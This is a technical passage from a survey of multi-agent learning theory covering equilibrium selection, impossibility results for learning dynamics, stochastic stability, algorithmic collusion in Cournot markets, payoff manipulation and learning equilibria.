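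The two sensors described earlier fit this definition when the engineer sets each one's reward equal to its marginal contribution. The other two reward schemes do not fit, because equal shares can give the good sensor less than it contributes, and rewards for own detections can add up to more than the total value. The marginal-contribution scheme guarantees an average of at least 1.45 out of a possible 2.90. This is a weak guarantee here, since even the worst placement yields 1.82. Such a bound is more useful in a large system whose worst outcomes are close to zero.

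A similar argument works for costs. In a network where the delay on each link rises linearly with the number of users, no-regret agents incur on average at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total delay. Roughgarden also shows that for congestion games, which include these networks, smoothness arguments give the best possible worst-case bounds, even for Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

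No single share of the best total is guaranteed in all games, however. If a stag in the stag hunt were worth 400 to each hunter instead of 4, two agents that always hunted hare would still have no regret, but they would get less than 1 per cent of the best total. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the smoothness conditions somewhat restrictive. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) reports that a family of no-regret algorithms can also approach Nash equilibria in games where a smoothness argument proves that equilibria achieve the full best total.

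### Rules that ignore other agents' payoffs

Convergence to Nash equilibrium is harder to guarantee than convergence to correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibria form a simple convex set, so any average of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium, while Nash equilibria are the solutions of a more complicated fixed-point problem. Nash equilibrium also requires players to choose independently, but the choices of learners who respond to a shared history are likely to become correlated.

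In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell traced the difficulty of reaching Nash equilibrium to what the agents know. They call a rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Regret matching, gradient ascent and fictitious play are all uncoupled. A designer who does not know the other agents' payoffs has little choice but to use an uncoupled rule.

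Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one Nash equilibrium. The proof covers rules under which agents adjust their probabilities smoothly, continuously and without randomness, based only on the current strategies. The result holds whether or not the agents try to improve their payoffs.

One of their examples has three players in a circle, each with two actions. A player gets 1 if its action differs from the next player's and 0 otherwise, and the only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with probability 1/2. Suppose that an uncoupled rule converges in this game and in all games with slightly different payoffs. If the first player's probability moves slightly away from 1/2 while the others stay at 1/2, a small change to the third player's payoffs makes this new position the equilibrium. In the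 changed game, the first player must therefore stay there. Its own payoffs are the same in both games and it cannot take account of the third player's, so it must also stay there in the original game, even though the equilibrium is elsewhere.

The same applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects its own deviation. The rates at which small deviations from the equilibrium grow or shrink therefore add up to zero, so the deviations cannot all shrink and the rule does not converge.

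This result still leaves several ways to reach an equilibrium. Uncoupled rules can converge to correlated equilibria, as regret matching does, and to Nash equilibria in special families of games. One such family is two-player zero-sum games, where an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. A single designer can avoid the restriction by giving every agent the others' payoffs. An uncoupled rule that adds memory and random experimentation can also find Nash equilibria by search. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that remembering the last two periods is enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) in any game that has one.

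Simple rules may also fail less often than worst-case theorems of this sort suggest. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that a simple rule converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of games that have such an equilibrium and many players relative to the number of actions per player.

### A game that defeats every deterministic rule

Knowing the other agents' payoffs is not always enough either. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that there is a game in which no deterministic rule converges to the Nash equilibria from all starting points if the rule is continuous and stays at a Nash equilibrium once there. Continuous means that small changes in the current strategies lead to small changes in what follows. The result holds even for rules that use every player's payoffs.

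They also define convergence strictly, requiring a continuous measure of remaining distance that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors for two players, and its equilibria form a closed loop. A convergent rule would have to shrink the set of all strategy pairs, which has no hole, continuously onto this loop. That is impossible for the same reason that one cannot shrink a solid disc onto its rim without tearing it.

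Games with such a continuum of equilibria are degenerate, and a game with randomly chosen payoffs is almost never degenerate. Milionis and colleagues show that every nondegenerate game has a trivial convergent rule, which is to pick one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it. The theorem also does not apply to rules that involve chance. Even jumping repeatedly to a random pair of strategies will eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although it may take exponentially long.

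Settling for approximate equilibria does not entirely remove the problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier paper by Milionis and colleagues, considers the games produced by slightly changing the payoffs of the same game, a family that is not negligibly small. For these games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, no rule of this kind converges to the strategy pairs from which neither player can gain more than ε, for values of ε up to about 0.09. This result relies on a stronger assumption, that the rule stops at every approximate equilibrium.

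### The cost of computing an equilibrium

The trivial rule of moving straight towards an equilibrium requires finding one first. Finding one is PPAD-complete even for two players, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every problem in this class in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

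This hardness also limits learning. If agents could compute each update efficiently and reached an equilibrium of every game in a polynomial number of rounds, simulating them would be an efficient way to find equilibria. Learning that is fast in all games is therefore very unlikely to exist, whatever the agents know about each other. Agents may still be able to learn equilibria quickly in particular families of games, or in all games if learning can be slow in some. Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps little if the required accuracy increases with the size of the game, because finding one is then PPAD-complete too.

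Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, try to close the gap that slow convergence leaves between the hardness results and the impossibility theorem. They ask whether a rule that is easy to compute at each step could converge in every game, even if it took exponentially many steps. They also point out that the 2023 theorem needs both the degenerate game and the strict definition of convergence. Without them, convergent rules exist, but the known ones are hard to compute even for a single step.

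If a rule moves straight toward an equilibrium, one step shows the direction, so the equilibrium must lie on a known line. Biggar and colleagues prove that one can search a line for equilibria efficiently. If the step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would therefore be easy too.

They obtain a similar result for a more complex family of rules that approach different equilibria from different regions. They also show that a rule whose steps and measure of progress are both easy to compute would imply that PPAD and CLS, two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different, are equal. No one knows whether there is a rule with easy steps but no such measure. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule with easy steps that converges in every game would make finding an equilibrium easy, but they also give evidence that the usual kind of proof, which treats the rule as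 a black box, will not settle the conjecture.

Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, which is a problem even for a single designer who plans to compute it in advance and program it into every agent. But the hardness applies to the worst cases among large games, and a designer can solve a game as small as the stag hunt by hand. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that finding some equilibrium is easier in two-player repeated games than in games played once, because the folk theorem helps to construct one.

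A designer who can act as a mediator can instead compute the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, so a standard linear program finds this equilibrium efficiently when the game is written out as a payoff table. Agents that rely only on no-regret learning may settle on a worse one.

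## Theorems about learning rules that select efficient equilibria

A single designer can improve on standard learners by making each agent explore more when its payoffs are low. Agents then leave bad outcomes sooner than good ones, so they spend more time in the good ones. Several theorems show which outcome a group of such agents will favour, provided that exploration is very rare and every agent follows the rule.

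### Stochastic stability

Suppose two agents in the stag hunt always hunt the same animal. In each round they switch to the other animal with probability ξᵘ, where ξ is a small number and u is the payoff each of them is getting. They then leave stag with probability ξ⁴ and hare with probability ξ³. In the long run, the share of rounds in which they hunt stag is

ξ³/(ξ³ + ξ⁴) = 1/(1 + ξ).

This is 91 per cent if ξ is 0.1 and 99 per cent if ξ is 0.01. The starting point does not affect these shares, whereas under gradient ascent it determined the result.

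An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time agents spend in it does not shrink to zero as exploration becomes rarer. Here stag is stochastically stable and hare is not. When exploration is rare enough, agents spend almost all their time in stochastically stable outcomes, although they continue to leave them occasionally.

The exponents, called resistances, determine which outcomes are stable. A change with probability of about ε² has resistance 2, and as ε shrinks it becomes far rarer than a change with resistance 1. If all outcomes are equally easy to enter, the stable one is the hardest to leave. Otherwise, ease of entry matters too. The economist H. Peyton Young published a general test in 1993. Each candidate outcome's score is the lowest total resistance of any set of exits, one from every other outcome, whose routes all lead to the candidate. The candidate with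 the lowest score is stochastically stable.

### A rule that selects the best pure equilibrium

In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, Pradelski and Young (2010) designed a "completely uncoupled" learning rule, meaning that each agent observes only its own actions and payoffs. An agent can follow the rule without knowing that other agents exist. It stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a label called its "mood", which determines how it searches.

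1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with a small probability ε it tries a different one. If the trial earns more than the benchmark, the agent adopts the new action with a probability that rises with the gain. Otherwise it goes back.
2. If a content agent's payoff changes when it has not experimented, another agent must have moved. The agent becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall, and repeats its action for another round.
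3. If the payoff is above the benchmark again, a hopeful agent becomes content and takes the new payoff as its benchmark. If the payoff is below the benchmark again, a watchful agent becomes discontent.
4. A discontent agent plays at random. After each round it may accept the action it has just played and become content, with a probability that rises with the payoff.

An agent adopts a successful trial with probability ε^G, where the exponent G falls as the gain rises. A discontent agent accepts its action with probability ε^F, where F falls as the payoff rises. Pradelski and Young keep G below 1/2 and F below 1/(2n), where n is the number of agents.

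They illustrate the rule with a game that resembles the stag hunt.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **Play B** | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

(A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria. Both players do better at (B, B), but A is the safer action, and a naive learner moves towards B only if its partner plays B more than 60 per cent of the time.

To leave either equilibrium, one agent has to experiment twice in a row, which has resistance 2. The partner becomes discontent after two rounds of lower payoffs, and its random play then makes the first agent discontent too. The two equilibria are therefore equally hard to leave, but B, B is easier to enter. With the functions in Pradelski and Young's example, the resistance for two discontent agents to settle on B, B is 0.10, compared with 0.12 for A, A. Young's test gives totals of 4.50 for B, B and 4.52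 for A, A, so B, B is stochastically stable.

The rule favours a high total payoff even though no agent needs to know the total. Discontent agents accept their actions independently, so the probability that they all accept is the product of their individual probabilities, and the exponents add. When F is linear, the sum of the exponents is lowest where the sum of the payoffs is highest.

The general theorem covers every game that has at least one pure equilibrium and is interdependent, meaning that any group of agents can always change the payoff of somebody outside the group. In these games, the agents spend almost all their time in the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The stag hunt described earlier is not quite interdependent, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does. If a lone hare hunter got 3.1 because it had no competition, the theorem would apply and the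 agents would mostly hunt stag.

Which outcome has the highest total payoff depends on the units the designer uses to measure each agent's payoffs. Multiplying one agent's payoffs by ten gives that agent more weight in the selection, so the designer has to decide how to compare one agent's gains with another's.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule favours mutual defection, the only equilibrium. From mutual cooperation, one agent can experiment with defection, earn more and adopt it. The total resistance of these steps is below 1.5, whereas leaving an equilibrium has resistance 2. The limit on F keeps the combined resistance of entering any outcome below 1/2, so a high total payoff can never make up for this difference.

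If a game has no pure equilibrium, the agents favour outcomes with a high total payoff and a low incentive to deviate. The relative weight of the two depends on the slopes of F and G.

### Maximising the total, equilibrium or not

A single designer may not need an equilibrium. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) considers wind farms, where each turbine slows the wind that reaches others. Rewarding each turbine for its marginal contribution, as in the sensor example, would require knowing how the turbines affect one another, and engineers do not understand the airflow well enough.

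Under their rule, agents have only two moods, content and discontent, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A content agent experiments with probability ε^c, where c is larger than the number of agents. Whenever its action or payoff differs from its benchmark, it accepts the new pair as its benchmark with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent agent plays at random and accepts the resulting action and payoff with the same probability, ε^(1 − u).

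An experimenter usually becomes discontent even if its payoff has risen. As a result, every settled outcome has the same resistance to leaving, c, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Selection therefore depends only on how easily each outcome is entered. In interdependent games, the stochastically stable outcomes are exactly those with the highest total payoff.

Dividing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs by 5 puts them on the required scale. Two discontent agents then settle on mutual cooperation with resistance 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The resistance is 1.2 if one exploits the other and 1.6 if both defect. When ε is small, the agents end up cooperating most of the time, although each would earn more by defecting.

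### Selecting for the worst-off player

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse a learning rule that favours the player with the lowest payoff. The rule works in games whose situation changes with the players' actions, and it allows equilibria in which players randomise. Each agent holds a belief about how the others act in every situation, and the rule divides time into long blocks called epochs.

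1. **Play.** During an epoch, each agent follows a fixed policy and observes the others' actions, or noisy signals of them.
2. **Test.** At the end, each agent decides at random whether to run a statistical test of its belief. The test asks whether the belief is within a small distance of the others' actual policies.
3. **Revise.** If the test rejects the belief, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where V is its expected discounted payoff under that belief and f is an increasing function.
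4. **Respond.** The agent adopts a smooth best response to its belief, which gives better actions a higher probability without ruling any out.

When every agent's belief passes the test, the policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. If one agent explores anyway, it can draw a belief that changes its own policy so much that no agent's belief is still accurate. All the agents then draw new beliefs and can reach any other equilibrium, which adds no further factor of ξ to the probability of the transition. The resistance to leaving an equilibrium is therefore the lowest f(V) among the agents, since the agent that earns least is the most likely to explore.

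Every equilibrium is equally easy to enter by this route, so the stochastically stable ones are the hardest to leave. If all agents use the same f, these are the equilibria that give the worst-off player the most. The stag hunt calculation at the start of this section simplifies the rule by replacing discounted values with the payoff of one round and leaving out the beliefs, the tests and the equilibrium in which hunters randomise.

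Pradelski and Young's rule adds up exponents because all the discontent agents must accept an outcome. Wang and Wu's rule uses the smallest exponent because a single agent can upset an outcome. The table shows what the three rules favour when agents cannot react to earlier rounds. It uses the stag hunt with a payoff of 3.1 for a lone hare hunter, and Chicken from earlier.

| | Pradelski and Young | Marden and colleagues | Wang and Wu |
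|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | Both hunt stag: 4, 4 | Both hunt stag: 4, 4 | Both hunt stag: 4, 4 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Both defect: 1, 1 | Both cooperate: 3, 3 | Both defect: 1, 1 |
| **Chicken** | One swerves: 4, 1 or 1, 4 | Both swerve: 3, 3 | Each swerves half the time: 2, 2 |

In Chicken, helping the worst-off player lowers the total payoff. When exactly one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the payoffs sum to 5. The equilibrium in which both drivers randomise gives each of them 2 on average, so the sum falls to 4.

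A designer can also give different agents different functions f. An agent with a lower f than the others at the same payoff explores more readily, which pushes selection towards equilibria that it prefers.

### Memory and collusion

Wang and Wu apply their rule to repeated games by treating the last L rounds of public signals as the current situation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with discount factor γ, agents that remember a single round can play a version of grim trigger, cooperating only at the start and after a round of mutual cooperation. As before, this is an equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3. When γ is above 1/3 and the agents make few errors, the rule therefore favours cooperation, or something very close to it. The threat of retaliation makes cooperation an equilibrium here, whereas under the rule of Marden and colleagues it persists even though a player would gain by defecting.

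If the other learning parameters stay fixed, giving agents a longer memory never lowers the payoff selected for the worst-off player, as measured by f and by the agents' beliefs. Agents can ignore the extra rounds they remember, so every equilibrium available with the shorter memory is still available with the longer one.

This has an unwelcome consequence for markets. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, each chooses a whole number of units, and the price is 12 minus total output. In the equilibrium of a single round, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns a profit of 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, which would maximize their combined profit.

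A firm that broke such an arrangement by producing 4 or 5 would earn 20 in that round. If both firms then produce 4 for two rounds before returning to 3, the deviating firm gains 2 at first and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. It therefore has no reason to deviate if γ + γ² is at least 1, which requires γ to be at least about 0.62. Two rounds of memory are enough for this scheme, and producing 4 forever remains an equilibrium.

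Wang and Wu's theorem uses punishment schemes of this kind to show which equilibrium learning selects. It applies when firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe outputs accurately enough, and when some combination of outputs would give every firm more profit than competition does. The learning parameters can then be chosen so that, in every stochastically stable outcome, the firm with the lowest profit earns more than the lowest competitive profit. If the firms also have identical costs and equal outputs can maximise joint profit, they can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly result.

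The proof needs only one collusive equilibrium in which the worst-off firm earns more than it would under competition. Since the rule favours the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off firm, any equilibrium it selects must be about as good for that firm. No firm is programmed to maximise joint profit.

The conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" are demanding. All firms must use the same rule with the same f, and the theorem shows only that suitable learning parameters exist. The algorithm also differs from the ones in empirical work on collusion. Selecting for the worst-off firm does not account for customers, whose price rises from 4 to 6 in the example.

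### Related rules for larger games

Other papers combine the same elements in different ways. Wang and Wu describe a learning rule from Jindani's *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games* (2022) that also uses belief tests and payoff-dependent experiments. The rule selects efficient equilibria in two-player repeated games where strategies have limited memory, and it is connected to theories of bargaining. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) presents a rule that leads agents to efficient coarse correlated equilibria.

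For stochastic games, where actions change the situation, Wang and Wu mention two approaches. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) use one-bit feedback to select approximate equilibria in which nobody randomises. Their criterion is a sum of transformed payoffs, which is closer to Pradelski and Young's standard than to the payoff of the worst-off player. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) apply selection rules designed for one-shot games to games with a fixed last round, working backwards from that round. At each stage, the agents play a one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of later play. A rule such as log-linear learning, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, selects the equilibrium.

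Neural networks are more practical when a game has too many situations to list. Pareto Actor-Critic (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2023) trains one function to choose actions and another to estimate their value. According to Wang and Wu, it aims at Pareto-optimal equilibria in no-conflict games, where all players agree on which outcome is best. The stag hunt is such a game, but Chicken is not. Agents in a no-conflict game only have to become confident enough to choose the outcome they all prefer, so the question of whose preferred equilibrium should win does not arise.

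### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

The earlier impossibility theorems concern rules that converge, in most cases smoothly and without randomness. The rules in this section jump at random between outcomes and never settle permanently. An agent at an equilibrium will eventually experiment again, so these rules also violate the condition that play stays at an equilibrium once it reaches one.

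Pradelski and Young state that their agents spend a high proportion of rounds in an equilibrium but do not converge to one, even with high probability. They cite Babichenko's proof that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can achieve such convergence in all games. Their theorem also guarantees equilibrium play only in games that have a pure equilibrium. Wang and Wu cover games without pure equilibria, but their result is for approximate equilibria.

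The hardness of computing equilibria is no obstacle either, because none of these theorems promises a result within a reasonable time.

### Waiting times and small games

In the simplified stag hunt, lowering ξ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the share of time two agents spend on stag from 91 to 99 per cent. But if they start with hare, it also lengthens their average wait before switching to stag from 1,000 rounds to a million. In Wang and Wu's actual rule, the wait is measured in epochs, and each epoch has to be long enough for test errors to be rarer than exploration.

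If a designer starts with frequent exploration and reduces it too quickly, the agents can get stuck hunting hare. They leave hare in round t with probability ξ³, where ξ is the exploration rate in that round. If ξ shrinks faster than about t^(−1/3), for example like t^(−1/2), these probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the agents will hunt hare forever.

Pradelski and Young's example shows how small ε may have to be. The totals for its two equilibria differ by only 0.02, so if we ignore constant factors, the agents spend ε^(−0.02) times as long at the better one. At ε = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1. A ratio of 9 to 1 would require an ε of about 10⁻⁴⁸. The steepest F that their conditions allow in this game would raise the difference to almost 0.125, and an ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ would then give 9 to 1. But leaving the worse equilibrium would still take on the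 order of 10¹⁵ rounds. Pradelski and Young do not claim that their conditions are the best possible, so other functions may work faster.

Learning takes even longer with more agents. Under the rule of Marden and colleagues, c must exceed the number of agents, so ten agents with ε = 0.01 would each experiment less than once in 10²⁰ rounds on average. When all ten are discontent, they also have to find a good combination of actions by playing at random, and there are 1,024 combinations if each agent has two actions.

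Wang and Wu's rule needs a belief for every possible history. If two firms each choose among seven outputs, a round has 49 possible results. A memory of two rounds gives 2,451 histories, and a memory of four rounds gives nearly 5.9 million. Wang and Wu acknowledge that this growth limits their method, and that the method also requires a model of the game and coordinated epochs and restarts.

These calculations cover only what the theorems guarantee, and agents may do well in practice with more exploration than the theorems allow. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) notes engineering applications of mood-based rules, especially in cognitive radio, where devices choose their own transmission settings. Such applications need their own tests, because a theorem about vanishing exploration guarantees little about a system that explores in one round out of a hundred.

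### When one agent does not comply

In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) examine what happens to the two-mood rule when one agent stops following it. If that agent plays at random, the others almost never stay content, because their payoffs keep changing for no reason they can detect. If it always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its partner learns to defect, because defecting gives the partner its highest payoff when the other agent's action is fixed.

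A self-interested designer can do more damage. In Shah and Marden's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while its partner gets 0. Shah and Marden construct a rule that makes one agent spontaneously discontent unless it is getting its highest possible payoff. The agent's random play then unsettles its partner until they reach the only stochastically stable outcome, in which the agent defects and the partner cooperates.

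Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule that leads to the highest total payoff in all interdependent games has this problem. In some game, an agent gains by switching to another rule. The agent can do this by keeping the original rule but feeding it false payoffs. In the dilemma, suppose it replaces 0.5 with 0.02, 0.2 with 0.01 and 0.8 with 0.9. The apparent total is then 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 for the outcome in which this agent defects alone. The agents therefore move to the second outcome, and this agent actually gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. The other agent cannot detect the manipulation because it sees only its own actions and payoffs.

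Wang and Wu's rule gives designers a similar incentive. Suppose that the exponents in Chicken are average payoffs, and one designer divides its agent's exponent by four. The lower of the two agents' exponents is now 1 when that agent drives straight on and the other swerves, 0.5 when both randomise, and 0.25 when that agent swerves alone. The rule selects the outcome where this lower exponent is largest, so the agent gets 4 instead of 2, and its partner gets 1.

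Shah and Marden suggest that agents may need to communicate or coordinate to resist such deviations. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) describes agents that coordinate through a kind of handshake. In the first few rounds, each agent uses its moves to signal its payoffs, and both then play an efficient equilibrium that their designers agreed on in advance. An agent switches to a no-regret rule if its partner gets the handshake wrong or if its own regret later exceeds a threshold.

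This protects the agents against impostors, but it shuts out cooperative newcomers who do not know the code. Loftin and colleagues prove that a newcomer cannot be guaranteed to cooperate with such a population without first learning its conventions.

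## Theorems about choosing a learning rule when others choose theirs

Shah and Marden's result means that designers cannot count on one another to keep using a learning rule that leads to the highest total payoff. An arrangement can last only if their choices of rule are in equilibrium in the learning game between them.

### Learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz define a learning equilibrium as a pair of learning algorithms such that neither designer gains by replacing its own, whatever game the agents turn out to be playing. Let U₁(M, π, ρ) be the first agent's long-run average payoff in game M when it uses algorithm π and its partner uses ρ. The first designer has no reason to switch if

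U₁(M, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(M, π, ρ) for every other algorithm π′ and every payoff table M.

The same must hold for the second designer. The agents initially know their actions but not the payoffs, so the same pair of algorithms must pass this test in every game of that size, including the stag hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, without any assumption about how likely each game is.

An efficient learning equilibrium also has a time limit, a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required accuracy. Within that limit, the agents must earn about as much as in a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and deviating must stop being profitable. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that a deviation hardly looks irrational if the deviator loses by it only after exponentially many rounds.

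They construct such an equilibrium for two agents that observe both actions and both payoffs after every round. Each agent has k actions.

1. **Explore.** The first agent plays each of its actions k times in a row, while the second keeps cycling through its own. After k² rounds they have seen the whole payoff table.
2. **Settle.** Both agents compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and play it from then on.
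3. **Punish.** If one agent departs from this plan, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and tries to make the deviator's payoff as low as possible.

An agent's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. Every Nash equilibrium gives each agent at least its security level, and punishment holds a deviating agent to about that level, so deviating brings no lasting gain.

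The difficult part is punishing an agent before knowing the payoffs. The punisher assumes that every combination of actions it has not yet seen would give the deviator the lowest possible payoff. It plays the strategy that would hurt the deviator most under this assumption, and corrects the assumption whenever it sees a new combination. Over a long enough stretch of rounds, the deviator either earns no more than about its security level or reveals a new combination. There are only k² combinations, so the deviator can soon no longer profit from the punisher's ignorance.

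This construction works with any Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, so it does not solve the selection problem. In the stag hunt, the agents learn the payoffs in four rounds of exploration, and their shared rule forms a learning equilibrium whether it then has them play stag or hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settle on mutual defection.

Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore give a second version, which aims for the highest total payoff and lets the agents pay each other. Suppose the outcome with the highest total gives one agent 10 and the other 1, and each has a security level of 3. If the first pays the second between 2 and 7, both do at least as well as they could under punishment. No payment is needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation already gives each agent 3 and punishment would leave it with 1.

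With more than two agents, the others may have to coordinate as if they were one player to punish a deviating agent, and the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of agents. Results for particular families of games can be stronger. *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2007) presents a learning equilibrium that holds whatever the resources cost to use and also achieves the optimal social cost.

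### When agents cannot see each other's payoffs

An efficient learning equilibrium may not exist if each agent sees the other's actions but not the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look the same to the row player.

| Actions | Row player's payoff in both games | Column player's payoff in game 1 | Column player's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 6 | 0 | 9 |
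| Top, Right | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 500 | 10 |

The only equilibrium is Bottom and Right in game 1, and Top and Left in game 2. An efficient learning equilibrium would have to lead the agents to the equilibrium of whichever game they are playing. But in game 2, the column player can behave exactly as it would in game 1. The row player cannot tell the difference, so they end up at Bottom and Right, where the column player gets 10 instead of 9 and the row player gets 1 instead of 6.

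The problem disappears if both agents always receive the same payoff. Each agent then needs to see only its own actions and payoffs. The agents play at random until they have very probably tried every combination, and from then on each repeats the action it was playing when it first received its highest payoff. They use the first occasion because two combinations may tie for best, and agents that remembered different ones could miscoordinate.

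### How the designers reach an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Levine objected that this approach begs the question. They point out that an equilibrium restricts the starting states of all the learning rules jointly, and they see no reason to think a system would start that way.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's own construction fails in Chicken if both designers give their agent the first agent's part, which begins by swerving twice. In the second round, each agent expects the other to drive straight, but the other swerves. Each treats this as a deviation and punishes it, which in Chicken means driving straight. The agents therefore crash in every later round and get 0, although each could have guaranteed itself 1 by swerving.

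Unlike evolved players, designers can publish their algorithms or agree on a pair before deploying them. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest a mediator that recommends algorithms and side payments but cannot enforce them. The designers would follow the recommendation because none of them could gain by departing from it alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Learning equilibrium as a generalization of learning to optimize*, argue that learning equilibrium is the appropriate way to extend learning to optimise from one agent to several.

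This reply answers the objection only where designers communicate or some institution communicates for them. Even then, the designers still have to agree on one equilibrium.

### Good against some opponents and safe against the rest

A designer who cannot count on any agreement needs a standard that they can meet alone. Powers and Shoham proposed one in 2004 in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. Its three parts are targeted optimality against a chosen class of opponents, safety against anyone else, and compatibility in self-play. Safety means earning at least about the security level. Compatibility means earning at least about as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium Pareto-dominates.

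Targeted optimality has to be limited to a class of opponents because no agent can do well against every opponent. One opponent might cooperate until the agent defects and then defect forever, while another might cooperate until the agent cooperates and then defect forever. Whatever the agent does first, one of them would defect from then on. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, therefore ask only for the best result still available after an initial period of exploration. They also strengthen compatibility by requiring self-play to be Pareto-efficient among all outcomes, not just among equilibria.

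The 2004 algorithm meets the original requirements when the target class consists of opponents that never change their strategy. It starts by bullying, which means committing to the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent learned to respond. It then switches to a best response if the opponent's strategy appears fixed, keeps bullying if that has worked well, and otherwise responds to the opponent's recent play. If its average payoff falls too low, it switches to the strategy that guarantees its security level.

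Powers and Shoham tested their new algorithm in a tournament of 200,000-round matches over many kinds of game. Against every opponent except itself, it earned more in the last 20,000 rounds than any other entrant did. A simple bully earned more against the new algorithm than the algorithm earned against itself, because the algorithm always gave way to the bully. A designer who knew that everyone else used the algorithm would therefore have a reason to build a bully.

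Safety makes that weakness unavoidable in Chicken. If an opponent always drives straight, a safe agent has to swerve almost every time to keep its average payoff near 1, which gives the opponent's designer nearly 4. Two safe agents cannot both average 4 against each other, so at least one designer would gain by switching to an agent that always drives straight. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms cannot form a learning equilibrium in this game. Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm avoids the problem by being unsafe, since it keeps crashing to punish a deviator. A lone designer may not want to risk those crashes in the hope of deterring the other side.

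### Exploiting a no-regret learner

No-regret learning satisfies the safety requirement, but other agents can still exploit it. In the teaching game from Shoham and colleagues, a row player that commits to playing Up just over a third of the time earns nearly 11/3 instead of 2. A no-regret column player then earns about 2/3, instead of the 1 it would have earned if the row player had not tried to teach it. This is barely more than the column player's security level, since it can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing Left two-thirds of the time.

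No schedule of moves would earn the row player more in the long run than this fixed mixture, because the column player has only two actions. When the learner has a third action, a strategist may earn more by changing its behaviour over time. In the following game, the row player is the strategist and the column player is the learner.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
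| **Down** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 1 |

The strategist wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but the learner prefers Middle if the strategist plays Down more than half the time. No fixed mixture earns the strategist more than 2.

Now suppose the strategist plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner that always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. The learner plays Left for the first 500 rounds. After about 50 rounds of Down, Right has the highest total, so the learner switches to it. Middle does not catch up with Right until the very end. The strategist gets 2 in about 550 rounds and 4 in about 450, for an average of 2.9.

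The learner earns an average of 1 per round over 1,000 rounds. It has no ordinary regret, because always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 1,000 in total, and always playing Left would have earned only 550. But switching to Middle in the 450 rounds when it played Right would have doubled its payoff in those rounds, so it has a swap regret of 0.45 per round.

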